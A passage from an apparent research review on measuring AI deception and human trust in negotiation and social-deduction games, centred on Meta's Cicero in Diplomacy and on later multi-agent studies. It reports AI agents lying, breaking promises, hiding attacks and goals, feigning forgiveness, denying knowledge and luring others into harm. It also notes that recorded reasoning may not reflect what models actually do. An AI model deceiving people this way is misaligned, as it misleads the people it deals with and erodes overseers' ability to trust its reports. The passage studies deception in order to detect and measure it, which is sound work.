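Meta removed personal details from what Cicero read, as the previous section described, and blocked outgoing messages that contained web addresses, email addresses or common names. Filtering toxic language was harder because a general-purpose filter might flag "Let's attack France", an ordinary message in Diplomacy. The team started with an existing list of offensive words and added insults found in past games and in the model's own output. These filters caught 3 of about 1,300 drafts. Toxic drafts were so rare that a short pilot could easily miss them.

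No filter can judge whether a player is becoming upset, so a person has to watch as well. In Gressel and colleagues' study, software scanned messages for signs of anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a research assistant read the chats twice a day. For a moderate concern, the team planned to pause both of the participant's chats, phone the participant the same day and offer withdrawal. For a severe one, they planned to end the session and refer the participant to counselling. The researchers reported no such events.

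Two checks a day are reasonable for a week of texting, but a two-hour game needs someone watching live. That person should be able to stop the game but not rewrite the agent's messages, because editing them would make the agent partly a human player. The same stop rule should apply in the all-human comparison games. Otherwise researchers will remove the most heated games from one group and keep them in the other.

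### A fixed model and full records

The model should stay the same throughout the study. Gressel and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for summaries, but switched the conversation to GPT-4o when Claude was unavailable. In a negotiation game, a switch like this would replace the AI player halfway through an alliance. It would be better to pause the game, or to record the switch and analyse that game separately.

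Companies also retire models. The Claude model in the romance-scam study was no longer available by July 2026, according to Anthropic's statement to Greenberg, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Eckhaus and colleagues released their code and used a model that others can download and run themselves, but this meant using a weaker agent. Researchers who want to test the strongest current model can also run some of the games with a downloadable one, which would give later studies something to compare with.

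Eckhaus and colleagues also kept unusually good records, saving every message and vote with its time, along with the instructions the model received at each moment. A negotiation study should add the drafts that filters rejected, the reason for each rejection, the moves the agent planned when it wrote each message, and anything the human monitor did. It should also record which messages the agent had already processed each time it wrote. Suppose Cicero promises England a truce just after France has warned Cicero that England is about to attack. Researchers can't tell whether Cicero ignored the warning or hadn't yet processed it unless they know which messages had reached the machine handling its conversation with England and been processed there.

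## Measuring whether the AI deceives

Even with complete records of a game, researchers have to decide what to count as deception. Suppose England offers to support Germany's fleet into Sweden, and Germany agrees to go there. Germany could mislead England in several ways:

- A *lie* is a statement that the sender believes to be false and makes in order to mislead. Germany lies if it has already decided to attack Norway when it agrees.
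- A broken commitment doesn't require a lie. Germany may agree sincerely, then hear that France is about to attack, and send the fleet to Denmark without telling England.
- In an *omission*, a player leaves out something the other player needs to know to avoid a false belief. Germany may go to Sweden as promised but keep quiet about a deal with Russia to attack England next year.
- In a *bluff*, a player pretends to have a strength, role or plan. Germany may claim that Russia will help it take Norway, hoping that England will retreat. A spoken bluff is usually also a lie, but players can bluff with moves alone, for example by massing fleets on a border they don't intend to cross.

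Omissions are the hardest to count because Diplomacy players don't owe their opponents a full account of their plans. If every omission counted as deception, almost every player would be deceptive. Researchers therefore need a rule, such as treating an omission as deception only when the other player asked about the matter or would have given different orders if they had known.

### Asking the sender

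One way to measure deception is to have players label their own messages as true or false, as Peskov and colleagues did in 2020 in twelve all-human games of Diplomacy. The senders labelled 842 of the 17,289 messages, about 5 percent, as lies. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, sorted these lies by type and found that only 286 concerned moves. A few feigned trust or loyalty (28), gave a false excuse (27) or withheld information (24), and 459 were classed as "other". Researchers who only compare promised moves with orders would therefore miss about two-thirds of the admitted lies.

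A label records what the sender believed when writing, so a sincere promise stays "true" even if the sender later breaks it. Players who deceive with carefully chosen true statements may never label anything a lie. Peskov and colleagues told players that lying typically means saying something they know is false. In the later games with Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues also let people mark broken commitments, hedging about alliances and anything else they felt was deceptive. Because the definitions differ, the two sets of labels aren't directly comparable.

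In the games with Cicero, people marked 273 of their messages to Cicero and 45 of their messages to other people as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7 and 0.6 percent, but they divided both numbers by all the messages that people sent. Dividing each by the number of messages to that kind of recipient gives 5.3 and 2.0 percent. People still lied to Cicero more often than to other people, but less than three times as often rather than about six times.

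An AI has no equivalent of these labels. Researchers can ask a language model whether its message was a lie, but the answer is also generated text and may have little to do with how the model produced the message. *AI Deception* avoids this problem by defining deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than truth. Researchers can apply this definition without deciding whether a program has beliefs, but they must show a pattern rather than a single false statement.

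### Comparing messages with plans and moves

Wongkamjan and colleagues used logged intent, messages and final orders to define one score for broken commitments and another for persuasion. Let $a_{\text{msg}}^{i \to j}$ be a move that player $i$ promises player $j$, and $A_{\text{final}}^i$ the set of orders that $i$ finally submits. The score for a broken commitment is

$$BC = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_{\text{msg}}^{i \to j} \notin A_{\text{final}}^i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

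Agreeing to someone else's proposal counts as a promise. For persuasion, $a_{\text{msg}}^{i \to j}$ is instead a move that $i$ suggests to $j$, and $A_{\text{intent}}^j$ is what $j$ planned beforehand:

$$Per = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_{\text{msg}}^{i \to j} \in A_{\text{final}}^j \text{ and } a_{\text{msg}}^{i \to j} \notin A_{\text{intent}}^j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the scores depend on what Germany had planned and what it then does:

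| Germany's plan before talking | Germany's final order | Germany broke a commitment | England persuaded Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea | Sweden | 0 | 1 |
| Sweden | Sweden | 0 | 0 |
| North Sea | Norway | 1 | 0 |
| North Sea | Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| North Sea | North Sea | 1 | 0 |

The last three rows have the same scores, although an attack on Norway is a betrayal and a move to Denmark may be a hasty defence against France. Wongkamjan and colleagues count both as deception because England may waste its support on a fleet that never arrives. That is a reasonable measure of how much Germany misled England, but to tell whether Germany lied, researchers need to know its plan when it agreed. A program can log its plan with every message, but people would have to stop and type theirs each time.

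England made a promise too. If Germany sails to Sweden and England's orders don't include the support, England has both persuaded Germany and broken a commitment. A study of deception should count these cases separately, because in them a false promise was followed by the move it was meant to bring about.

Even then, the persuasion score doesn't show why Germany changed its plan. Germany may have gone to Sweden because of a threat from Russia. The score also leaves out persuasion that keeps a plan in place, such as talking Germany out of abandoning a move it had already entered.

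Finding the promised moves is difficult. Diplomacy experts helped annotate 8,878 messages to train the software, and about half contained no intended move. Only 598 gave complete information, since players rarely name the unit, its location and its destination. The software uses only one previous message as context, so it misses promises that develop over a long conversation. It also misses alliances that don't involve a specific move. In one game, a person playing Italy deceived Cicero, playing Turkey, by agreeing to work together against Austria, but the agreement included no specific move for the software to check.

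### How often Cicero broke its promises

Wongkamjan and colleagues flagged the following broken commitments in the 24 games:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged | Rate | Corrected rate | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 0.55% | 10.9% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 0.88% | 8.6% |
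| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% | 0.42% | 7.0% |

The corrected rates allow for the software's mistakes. Its precision was 0.51, meaning that about half of the messages it flagged really broke a commitment. Its recall was 0.71, meaning that it flagged 71 percent of those that did. The number of correctly flagged messages equals both the flagged total times the precision and the real total times the recall, so

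$$\text{real total} = \text{flagged total} \times \frac{0.51}{0.71} \approx 0.72 \times \text{flagged total}$$

This correction assumes that the software is equally accurate on Cicero's messages and people's. If that is true, people still broke commitments to each other about twice as often per message as Cicero broke commitments to them. But the software may be more accurate on Cicero's messages, because Cicero's language model writes them to fit specific moves, while people's remarks are looser. If precision were 0.70 for Cicero's messages and 0.35 for people's, with the same recall, the two rates would be equal.

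The difference also depends on counting per message. Cicero wrote almost twice as much as a human player, and friendly chat lowers the rate without making the sender more reliable. Across all recipients, the software flagged almost the same number of broken commitments per seat, 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for people. The best denominator would be the number of promises, because other messages give the sender no commitment to break.

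Both Cicero and people tried to persuade in about 8 percent of their messages, but people succeeded almost twice as often as Cicero at persuading other people. The software is better at detecting persuasion, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. Even so, the comparison may be unfair to Cicero. Its planner proposes moves that the other player might make anyway, and if the person had already planned the move, the suggestion can't count as a success. People could also usually tell which players were Cicero, and may have turned down its suggestions for that reason.

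Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. Their evidence is stronger for persuasion than for deception. Both results concern a 2022 agent whose opponents knew that a computer was playing.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Meta said it had trained Cicero to be "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. On Reddit, MetaAI_Official wrote that Cicero "does not intentionally lie" to mislead opponents. *AI Deception* calls Cicero an expert liar, based on examples from its games.

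Cicero's planner kept recalculating, so Cicero could send a promise that matched its current plan and later break it without having intended to lie. But if Cicero then did not tell the other player that its plan had changed, it was deceiving them by omission from that moment on, and its designers made that possible.

This could explain two of the examples in *AI Deception*. In one, Cicero as Austria made a non-aggression agreement with Russia and later attacked. When the person playing Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it after making gains in Turkey. This reply isn't good evidence of why Cicero attacked, because the planner had chosen the move and the language model wrote the reply afterwards. In the other, Cicero as France agreed with England to keep a zone free of armies, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.

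Judging by the messages alone, premeditated deception explains Cicero's promise to defend England in the North Sea better than a change of plan does. *AI Deception* points out that Cicero made the promise only after planning the invasion with Germany, and that once England believed it, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. If Cicero had merely changed its plan, as Meta's defence holds, the plan would have had to switch from attack to defence and back again between those messages. This is possible, since the planner recalculated constantly. Checking what Cicero's plan was when it wrote to England would settle the question.

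After Cicero's infrastructure failed for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This was false whatever Cicero planned to do in the game, but its broken-commitment score would be zero because it had not promised a move. The excuse probably came from the training data, since people who disappear from an online game do give excuses like this.

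*AI Deception* shows that Cicero deceived people, but not how often, because the researchers chose its examples for being deceptive. Meta's phrase "largely honest" fairly describes most of Cicero's promises about moves, but not Cicero as a whole, because it keeps quiet about its attacks. "Expert liar" is also an exaggeration, because Cicero broke its promises no more often than people did and was half as persuasive.

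### Offers that are too good to be true

A player can also judge an offer before knowing whether the other player will keep it. Wongkamjan and colleagues built a detector in 2025 that asks what each side would gain or lose if the offer were false. Player $j$ promises a move $\hat{a}_j$ and asks player $i$ to make the move $\hat{a}_i$. Their alternative moves are $a_j$ and $a_i$. The function $u$, taken from Cicero, estimates a player's future result for any combination of moves. The detector calculates three values:

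$$\text{Bait} = u_i(\hat{a}_i, \hat{a}_j) - u_i(a_i, \hat{a}_j)$$

$$\text{Switch} = u_i(\hat{a}_i, \hat{a}_j) - u_i(\hat{a}_i, a_j)$$

$$\text{Edge} = u_j(\hat{a}_i, a_j) - u_j(a_i, a_j)$$

Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting the offer if it is genuine. Switch is what the recipient loses if the sender doesn't keep the promise. Edge is what the sender gains when the recipient accepts a false offer instead of ignoring it.

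As an invented example of England's offer, suppose Germany can expect 20 percent of the final score if it sails to Sweden with England's support, 16 percent if it goes to the North Sea instead, and 11 percent if it sails to Sweden and England betrays it. Bait is then 4 points, which makes the offer attractive, and Switch is 9, which makes it dangerous to accept. If England plans a betrayal and expects 19 percent when Germany sails to Sweden but 15 percent when Germany doesn't, Edge is 4, so the offer is worth faking.

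England's promise may still be honest. None of the three values measures whether England would do better by betraying Germany than by keeping its word, and England might do best by giving the support it promised. The values therefore show only an opportunity for deception. This is one reason to combine them with the wording of the message, as Wongkamjan and colleagues do in a classifier trained on the lie labels from the 2020 games.

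The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies, and 95 percent of the messages it flagged were lies. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, flagged nearly half of all messages when asked directly whether they were deceptive. If only 80 of 1,000 messages are lies, a detector that flags 500 is wrong about at least 420 of them. The researchers also tried flagging a message when at least half of its proposed orders differed from what Cicero would expect the sender to do without any negotiation. This rule can flag honest messages, because honest players also change their moves after talking.

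The classifier's 95 percent precision is impressive, but precision doesn't account for the lies it misses. The classifier was also designed to make people pause before accepting a suspicious offer, not to measure an AI's honesty. Researchers who want to use it on a hidden AI would first have to test it on AI messages, and they can't get the lie labels for that test from the AI.

### Reading the agent's private reasoning

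Many current agents write down their reasoning before they send a message. O'Neill and colleagues used this text to estimate how often agents in their conquest game set out to deceive. In the games without people, a mixed group of six models sent a deceptive message in 20.2 percent of negotiations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31.2 percent. The researchers couldn't calculate a rate for people because people's reasoning isn't recorded.

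O'Neill and colleagues compared how often each side kept its agreements. People kept 65.4 percent, the mixed group 70.2 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.7 percent. They call people significantly less reliable than AI agents, but the difference was significant only for Gemini, not for the mixed group (p = .43).

Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived more than the mixed group and also kept more of its agreements. Both are possible because a player can deceive without promising anything. In one game, an agent playing Yellow hid from Blue that their secret goals conflicted. After Blue betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, used Blue's support and then betrayed Blue to win. If researchers had counted only broken agreements, they would have missed the hidden goal and the false forgiveness.

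O'Neill and colleagues also told agents to deceive when necessary. The share of negotiations with deception rose from 21 to 83 percent, while the share of agreements the agents kept fell only from 71 to 62 percent. Most of the extra deception therefore did not result in a broken agreement. The deception helped the agents, raising their win rate from 22 to 33 percent.

Private reasoning can even show that a true statement is part of a deception. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes games of Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Mafia, between teams of AI agents. In one game, an evil player noted privately that she would inherit the Demon's role if the other players executed him. She then publicly urged them to do it, correctly calling him the Demon. She added that if the game continued afterwards, they should next execute another player, who was in fact innocent.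 Checking whether her accusation was true would not have revealed that she was using it to set up the next execution.

But researchers can't take this kind of text at face value. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) recorded its agents' private thoughts but left them out of its measurements. The agents wrote these thoughts because their instructions asked for them, and a model may know that someone is recording them. Researchers also miss any deception that the model doesn't write down. Messages between allies are better evidence, because the allies have to act on them. In another of Patel's games, an evil player privately suggested that the Demon accuse him to gain the others' trust. The Demon did so, and the plan worked. Cicero's messages to Germany about the North Sea are similar evidence, and researchers can collect such messages from people too.

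### Outside judges

Researchers can also have a judge outside the game read the messages. When there are thousands of messages, the judge is usually another language model. The judge's findings depend heavily on the categories researchers give it and on what they know about the game.

Casey and colleagues show how much the definition of deception matters. In their game, four AI agents choose between four rooms. Three contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it, and the fourth is the "death room", where an agent loses a point. One agent knows which room that is, and the others don't know that anyone does. Nobody tells the informed agent to deceive, but its instructions describe its knowledge as secret and its goal as maximising its score.

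Three language models labelled the messages without knowing who was informed, which room was bad or how the game ended. Fixed rules then combined each model's labels with the facts of the game to assign a category, and the majority decided the final category. All three categories matched in 346 of 392 games. On a sample of 24 games, human annotators agreed with the final category 85 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

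Eight recent models acted deceptively in 73 percent of games overall, with rates ranging from 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 percent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 usually proposed the death room to another agent, while Grok 4.6 usually stayed silent or endorsed a plan that sent someone there. Only one of 392 games was categorized as a false statement about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge, and three were categorized as bluffs. Each game received only one category, so other games may also have contained false statements. Still, someone who counted only outright lies could report a rate near zero from the same games.

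When the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew the answer, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. For GPT-5.6 Sol it dropped from 90 percent to zero. But the number of games in the false-statement category rose from one to 42, and in 39 of those the informed agent denied having the information when asked. An agent can deceive by staying silent until someone asks it a direct question, and then it has to tell the truth, evade or lie. Warning players that an AI is present could likewise change how the AI deceives, because they would question it more.

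Game results would have been a poor measure of deception compared with the messages. At least one uninformed agent entered the death room in 94 percent of games, and still did in 81 percent of the games where the informed agent openly named the room. The other agents often didn't believe the warning.

Milkowski and Weninger (2026) found a very different pattern of AI deception in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*. They had copies of Llama 3.2 play 1,100 text-based games of Among Us, in which impostors secretly kill crewmates and then deny it in meetings. They used Gemini to sort deceptive statements into falsification, concealment and equivocation (vague language that misleads without being strictly false). Equivocation made up 91.2 percent, falsification 2.2 percent and concealment 0.7 percent, with the rest unclassified. Equivocation became more common as players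 voted more people out, but it didn't help impostors win.

Gemini's labels matched human ones 86 percent of the time on a sample of 50 statements, while two people matched each other 73 percent of the time. A more serious problem is that the equivocation category doesn't separate deception from honest uncertainty. A player who was near a room but "didn't really see what happened" is labeled as equivocating, whether they are an impostor avoiding suspicion or a crewmate telling the truth. The study reports these categories for crewmates as well as impostors, so some of the vagueness may be how the model writes. The low figure for concealment is also doubtful, because a judge that labels statements has nothing to label when a player stays silent. Casey and colleagues could find omissions because they knew what the informed agent was leaving out.

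Kao and colleagues avoided categories by having their judge name the mafia. The judge scored 52 percent on games with AI players and 59 percent on games with human players, but this is weak evidence that the AI players deceived better. The percentages cover 111 readings of AI transcripts and 87 of human ones, because the judge read each game again after every day of play. Even if those readings were independent, a gap of this size could easily be chance. Random guessing would also do slightly worse on the AI games, identifying at least one mafia player 38 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent in the human games. By the fourth day, when few games were left, the judge did better on the AI games, at 78 percent compared with 62.5 percent.

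The AI transcripts are also much longer. At the reported averages, an AI game contains about 29,500 words and a human game about 430. Kao and colleagues argue that length can't have overwhelmed the judge, because it did better with more days of text. But later days also add votes and killings, which are useful evidence regardless of message length. A fair comparison of deception would need games in which people and AI agents write similar amounts, and a judge that people have checked on both human and AI transcripts.

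### What games without people can't show

AI-only games are cheap and easy to repeat, and researchers can use them to learn how a model behaves when deception is advantageous, but not whether people would believe it. The agents that O'Neill and colleagues told to deceive won more often against other AI agents, which accepted 67.6 percent of offers without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3 percent for people. A strategy that works on agreeable opponents may fail against people who bargain harder and walk away more often.

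Even when an AI is honest, people may react to it differently than other AI agents do. In the games Casey and colleagues ran, agents that openly doubted a true warning entered the death room 44 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for agents that didn't. People might trust the warning more than the agents did, or less if they suspected a machine had sent it.

The games with Cicero allow a rare comparison of how an agent treats people and copies of itself, because it played with both in the same games. Cicero broke commitments in 0.76 percent of its messages to people and 0.58 percent of its messages to copies, a difference that could be due to chance. Its attempts at persuasion succeeded 10.9 percent of the time with people and 7.0 percent with copies. For this agent, AI-only games would have given a fair idea of how often it broke promises but would have underestimated its influence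 on people.

Milkowski and Weninger recommend mixed games of people and AI agents as the next step. O'Neill and colleagues have already run 82 such games, each with three AI agents. If researchers read those agents' private reasoning in the same way as in the AI-only games, they could find out whether the agents deceived people more or less often than they deceived each other.

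## Measuring whether people trust the AI

Suppose an AI playing Germany promises to keep its fleet out of the North Sea. The person playing England might send the English fleet elsewhere, or might reply "I trust you" and guard the sea anyway. To measure trust, researchers have to look at England's moves as well as its messages, and then check whether Germany kept the promise.

*Trust in action* means taking a risk that works out only if the other player keeps their word. Diplomacy players do this when they accept an offer, support someone else's attack or leave a border open. *Stated trust* is what players report when researchers ask them to rate another player or predict what that player will do. Trust is *well placed* when people rely on the promises the other player will keep and guard against the ones they will break.

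Questionnaires and observed choices can give different results. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose a partner to invest their points with. In the first rounds, people chose partners labelled as bots less often than human ones, even though they expected the bots to return at least as much. A questionnaire about expected returns would not have detected that reluctance. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2022) also distinguishes the preferences people state about AI partners from those their choices reveal.

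### Recording trust without alerting players

Measuring trust in action requires no extra questions, because the game already records offers and orders. It is harder to work out why a player took a risk. For example, England may leave the North Sea open because Russia is attacking Norway and the fleet has to go there. Recording players' planned moves helps. If England planned to guard the sea but changed the order after Germany's promise, the promise probably mattered. Asking every player for their planned moves also gives no hint that the study is about trust or AI.

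Researchers should measure the share of offers that people accept rather than the number, since an AI that writes twice as much will also make more offers. They should also consider what each player stood to lose. Leaving a home supply centre undefended is much stronger evidence of trust than ordering support from an idle army.

Stated trust is harder to record discreetly. Having players mark every message as true or false gives detailed data, but it also makes them look for lies. It is less conspicuous to ask players, just before they submit orders, what they expect two of their neighbours to do. If Germany has promised to go to Sweden but England predicts that Germany will attack Norway, England doesn't believe the promise. The question mentions neither lying nor AI, and good players already ask themselves this. Jiang and colleagues similarly asked people how many points they expected each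 partner to return. They asked after people had chosen, so the question couldn't influence that choice, though it could influence the next one.

Players can rate their opponents' trustworthiness at the end of the game, provided that everyone answers the same questions about all six opponents before any question mentions AI. However, a player whom Germany has just eliminated will probably rate Germany as untrustworthy, whatever they thought an hour earlier. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, people who gave higher trust ratings had contributed more to their group. Because they gave the ratings after ten rounds of play, it is unclear whether trust made them contribute more or a generous group made them more trusting.

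To find out whether trust is well placed, researchers can combine players' orders with the record of kept and broken promises:

$$W = P(\text{relied on it} \mid \text{promise kept}) - P(\text{relied on it} \mid \text{promise broken})$$

Suppose an AI makes 100 promises and keeps 80. People rely on 72 of the 80 it keeps and 9 of the 20 it breaks, so $W = 72/80 - 9/20 = 0.90 - 0.45 = 0.45$. If they had relied on all 100, they would have shown complete trust, but $W$ would be zero because they hadn't distinguished the promises the AI kept from those it broke. If an AI keeps every promise, $W$ is undefined, and researchers can only report how often people relied on it.

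Diplomacy suits this measure because players submit their orders simultaneously. England's final decision to rely on Germany can't cause Germany to betray England in the same turn. Germany may still have guessed the decision from their conversation, so promises that people openly say they are relying on are worth analyzing separately.

### Perceived lies in the games with Cicero

The most detailed data on stated trust come from the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, in which people marked the messages they thought were lies. They marked 1,005 of the 6,960 messages they received from Cicero (14.4 percent) and 162 of the 2,276 they received from each other (7.1 percent), although Cicero broke fewer commitments.

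For messages between people, senders' own labels make it possible to check these judgements:

| Messages between people | Recipient marked it as a lie | Recipient did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender labelled it a lie | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Sender did not | 157 | 2,074 | 2,231 |
| Total | 162 | 2,114 | 2,276 |

Recipients caught few of the lies, and few of their accusations were right:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{5}{45} \approx 11\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{5}{162} \approx 3\%$$

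Wongkamjan and colleagues report the result as 0.2 percent, but that figure divides the five detected lies by all 2,276 messages, most of which weren't lies. Players caught 11 percent of the 45 lies, and even that may overstate their ability to detect them. Someone who marked 7.1 percent of messages at random would catch about three of the 45 lies on average, and would catch five or more about one time in five. These games give no good evidence that people could detect each other's lies better than chance.

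However, the senders' labels are an unreliable standard. Experts read a sample of messages from four games and agreed with only 3 of the 75 lies that senders had labelled. They also identified 13 lies that senders hadn't labelled. Recipients did better when Wongkamjan and colleagues compared their judgements with the experts', catching 5 of 12 lies, but they also marked as lies 284 messages that the experts considered truthful. Whether measured against the senders' labels or the experts', more than 95 percent of the recipients' accusations were wrong.

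Cicero didn't label its messages, so nobody can calculate the same figures for it. The only available comparison is between the messages people marked as lies and the commitments the sender broke. For each broken commitment the software flagged, people marked about 19 messages as lies when the sender was Cicero and fewer than five when the sender was human. The marked messages aren't necessarily the ones that broke a commitment, but the difference is too large for broken commitments alone to explain.

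Some of the extra suspicion may have been reasonable. Cicero kept quiet about its attacks, and a player who lost a supply centre to a friendly neighbour could fairly feel deceived even though the neighbour had broken no specific promise. People may also have marked a message as a lie because it made no sense or because they recognised the sender as a bot.

A few very suspicious players could also have produced much of the difference. Each human seat received an average of 101 messages from Cicero, so ten people who marked every one as a lie would account for all 1,005 lie labels. To rule this out, researchers should compare how often each person marked Cicero's messages as lies with how often the same person marked human opponents' messages as lies, then average the differences.

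The survey results after the games were consistent with the totals. Players agreed in 45 percent of the 42 responses that human players had communicated transparently, and in 17 percent that the AIs had. In about half, they said they hadn't been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31 percent for other players. But these questions named the AIs, so the answers may partly reflect people's views of AI in general.

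People also lied more to Cicero than to each other, in 5.3 percent of the messages they sent it against 2.0 percent of those they sent other people. (The message counts behind these rates add up to 7,427, which is 32 more than the published total of 7,395. That is too few to change the result.)

Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero because they believed it doesn't hold grudges, but they don't report asking the players. People may also have lied because they expected Cicero to betray them first, felt less guilty about lying to a program, or were desperate because Cicero was winning. How often people lie to an AI is worth recording, but it doesn't show on its own how much they trust it.

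### People presented as AIs

Players could usually tell which opponents were Cicero, so their suspicion was partly a reaction to AI and partly a reaction to how Cicero played. Godazgar and colleagues ran a bargaining experiment in which all 2,234 participants were people, but the screen presented some of them to the others as AIs.

Three strangers divided 12 points by moving around an on-screen grid, without text messages. Any two could settle the division by holding the same square for ten seconds, which could leave the third with nothing. All three could also agree on a division. Each point's value fell steadily from £0.255 at the start of a round to zero after two minutes. The same three people played ten rounds, and one round chosen at random determined their bonus.

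Players saw a label on each opponent but not on themselves, so the people labelled AI had no reason to act like one. Half the groups read that their group might include AI agents trained on human play. The other half read that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent. The results in groups with both labels were:

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
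| Rounds in which the player joined the final deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings in those rounds | £0.996 | £0.873 |
| Points in opening offers from players labelled human | 3.33 | 2.39 |
| Points in opening offers from players labelled AI | 3.23 | 2.58 |

The last two rows cover players who faced one opponent of each kind. These players began by offering both opponents less than an equal share of four points, and much less to the one labelled AI.

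Worse terms accounted for 71 percent of the gap in earnings and exclusion from deals for the other 29 percent. The AI label cost players about £0.12 a round even when all three had accepted the deal. If the researchers had looked only at who got into agreements, they would have missed most of the effect. The same could happen in Diplomacy if researchers counted alliances and ignored who gained the supply centres.

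The gap didn't clearly shrink over the ten rounds. It was similar whether players believed the AI was acting independently (£0.160) or for a person (£0.148), but the estimate of this difference is imprecise, and the gap could be half as large when the AI acts for a person. There was little sign that people kept more for themselves in two-player deals with opponents labelled AI.

This is strong evidence of a label effect, because the same kind of player was behind both labels, but it is weaker evidence about trust. A deal became final after ten seconds, so nobody had to rely on a promise for long. Someone who offers an AI two points instead of three may trust it completely but think it will accept less or has no use for money. The closest equivalent to a betrayal was leaving a deal before the ten seconds were up. This happened in 13.4 percent of the deals forming between two players labelled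 human and 18.0 percent of those between two labelled AI, but the comparison mixes groups with different combinations of labels.

### A penalty that lasts and one that reverses

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found a lasting penalty in their two-by-two experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The 698 participants each played at least 50 rounds and couldn't exchange messages. The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and punishes persistent defection.

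People cooperated in 46 percent of rounds with the bot and 41 percent with another person. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel the bot's advantage. This belief made no clear difference in the first round. From the second round on, people cooperated less with a supposed bot even when it had made the same earlier moves as a supposed human. The researchers told another 190 people that they would probably do better by treating the bot like a human, but this made no difference.

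The penalty was still there after 50 rounds, but by then it reflected more than prejudice. S++ has an *aspiration level*, its expected payoff, which falls when partners defect. As the level falls, the algorithm becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. People defected more against labelled bots, which lowered the bots' aspiration levels further. The later rounds therefore include both people's reaction to the label and the bots' response to the extra defections.

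Jiang and colleagues found that people could overcome their initial reluctance. Their 975 participants played in groups of 15, each with five "selectors" and ten "candidates". Each round, a selector had 10 points, sent one question to two candidates and read their replies. The selector could then keep the points or give them all to one candidate, who received triple the amount and decided how many of the 30 points to return. Selectors never met the same pair of candidates twice.

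In the mixed groups, five candidates were bots running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is now well behind the best. They returned more than people did and kept their promises more reliably. In the first study, the researchers didn't reveal which candidates were bots, and selectors hardly noticed the difference:

| Hidden bots, first study | Bots | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average points returned | 19.1 | 11.4 |
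| Average return that selectors expected | 13.7 | 12.8 |
| Share of rounds in which selectors chose them | 41% | 45% |

Selectors blamed the bots when people disappointed them and credited people when the bots were generous. They could have done better by always choosing the longer reply, which would have picked a bot in 95 percent of the rounds that had one. The bots' replies averaged 120 characters, while people's averaged 48.

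Selectors made the best available choice in 57 percent of rounds in groups with bots, compared with 68 percent in groups without them. They still earned more, because the bots were so generous that even a poor choice often paid well. Researchers who judged trust by earnings would have wrongly concluded that people chose better when bots were present.

In the second study, the researchers told everyone that some candidates might be bots, and in half the groups an icon showed which ones were. With the icons, selectors chose bots in 36 percent of the first two rounds and people in 53 percent. In the second half of the game, they chose bots in 54 percent of rounds and people in 39 percent. They also learned to believe bots' promises and discount human ones, which selectors without the icons did not learn to do. Their trust became better placed, though they still expected bots to return less than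 the bots actually did.

The selectors may have been reluctant at first because they preferred to give 30 points to someone who could spend them. They didn't expect less from bots, so their reluctance wasn't necessarily distrust. Diplomacy players have no such charitable reason to favour a person, so researchers shouldn't assume that they would show the same reluctance.

A third study lasted 18 rounds instead of ten. With icons, selectors again moved from human candidates to bots. Without icons, they also chose bots more often than humans in the second half (50 versus 41 percent), but the main change over the game was that more selectors kept their points and trusted nobody. Those who predicted returns badly were the most likely to do this.

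### A label without a penalty

*Bounded Normative Equivalence* found almost no effect from labeling a bot as a human or an AI. Groups of three people and a bot played ten rounds. In each round, every member could put up to 100 tokens into a common pot, which the software multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among them. The average contribution differed by 0.4 tokens between groups that believed the bot was a human and groups that believed it was an AI, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3.75 tokens lower to 2.95 higher for the AI label. Ratings of trust and fairness also barely differed.

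The bot's strategy made no clear difference to contributions, which makes the result less reassuring for an AI negotiator. If people didn't respond to whether the fourth member was generous or selfish, they were unlikely to respond to its label. They also couldn't treat it differently from the other members, because contributing less to spite the AI would hurt the other two people in the group just as much.

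### Why the studies disagree

| | Godazgar and colleagues | Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | *Bounded Normative Equivalence* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players in each game | 3 | 2 | 3, from a group of 15 | 4 |
| Who had the AI label | People | Bots and people | Bots | Bots |
| Rounds | 10 | At least 50 | 10 or 18 | 10 |
| Text messages | None | None | One question, one reply | None |
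| What players saw | Each opponent's moves | The partner's moves | Each candidate's reply and return | Group total only |
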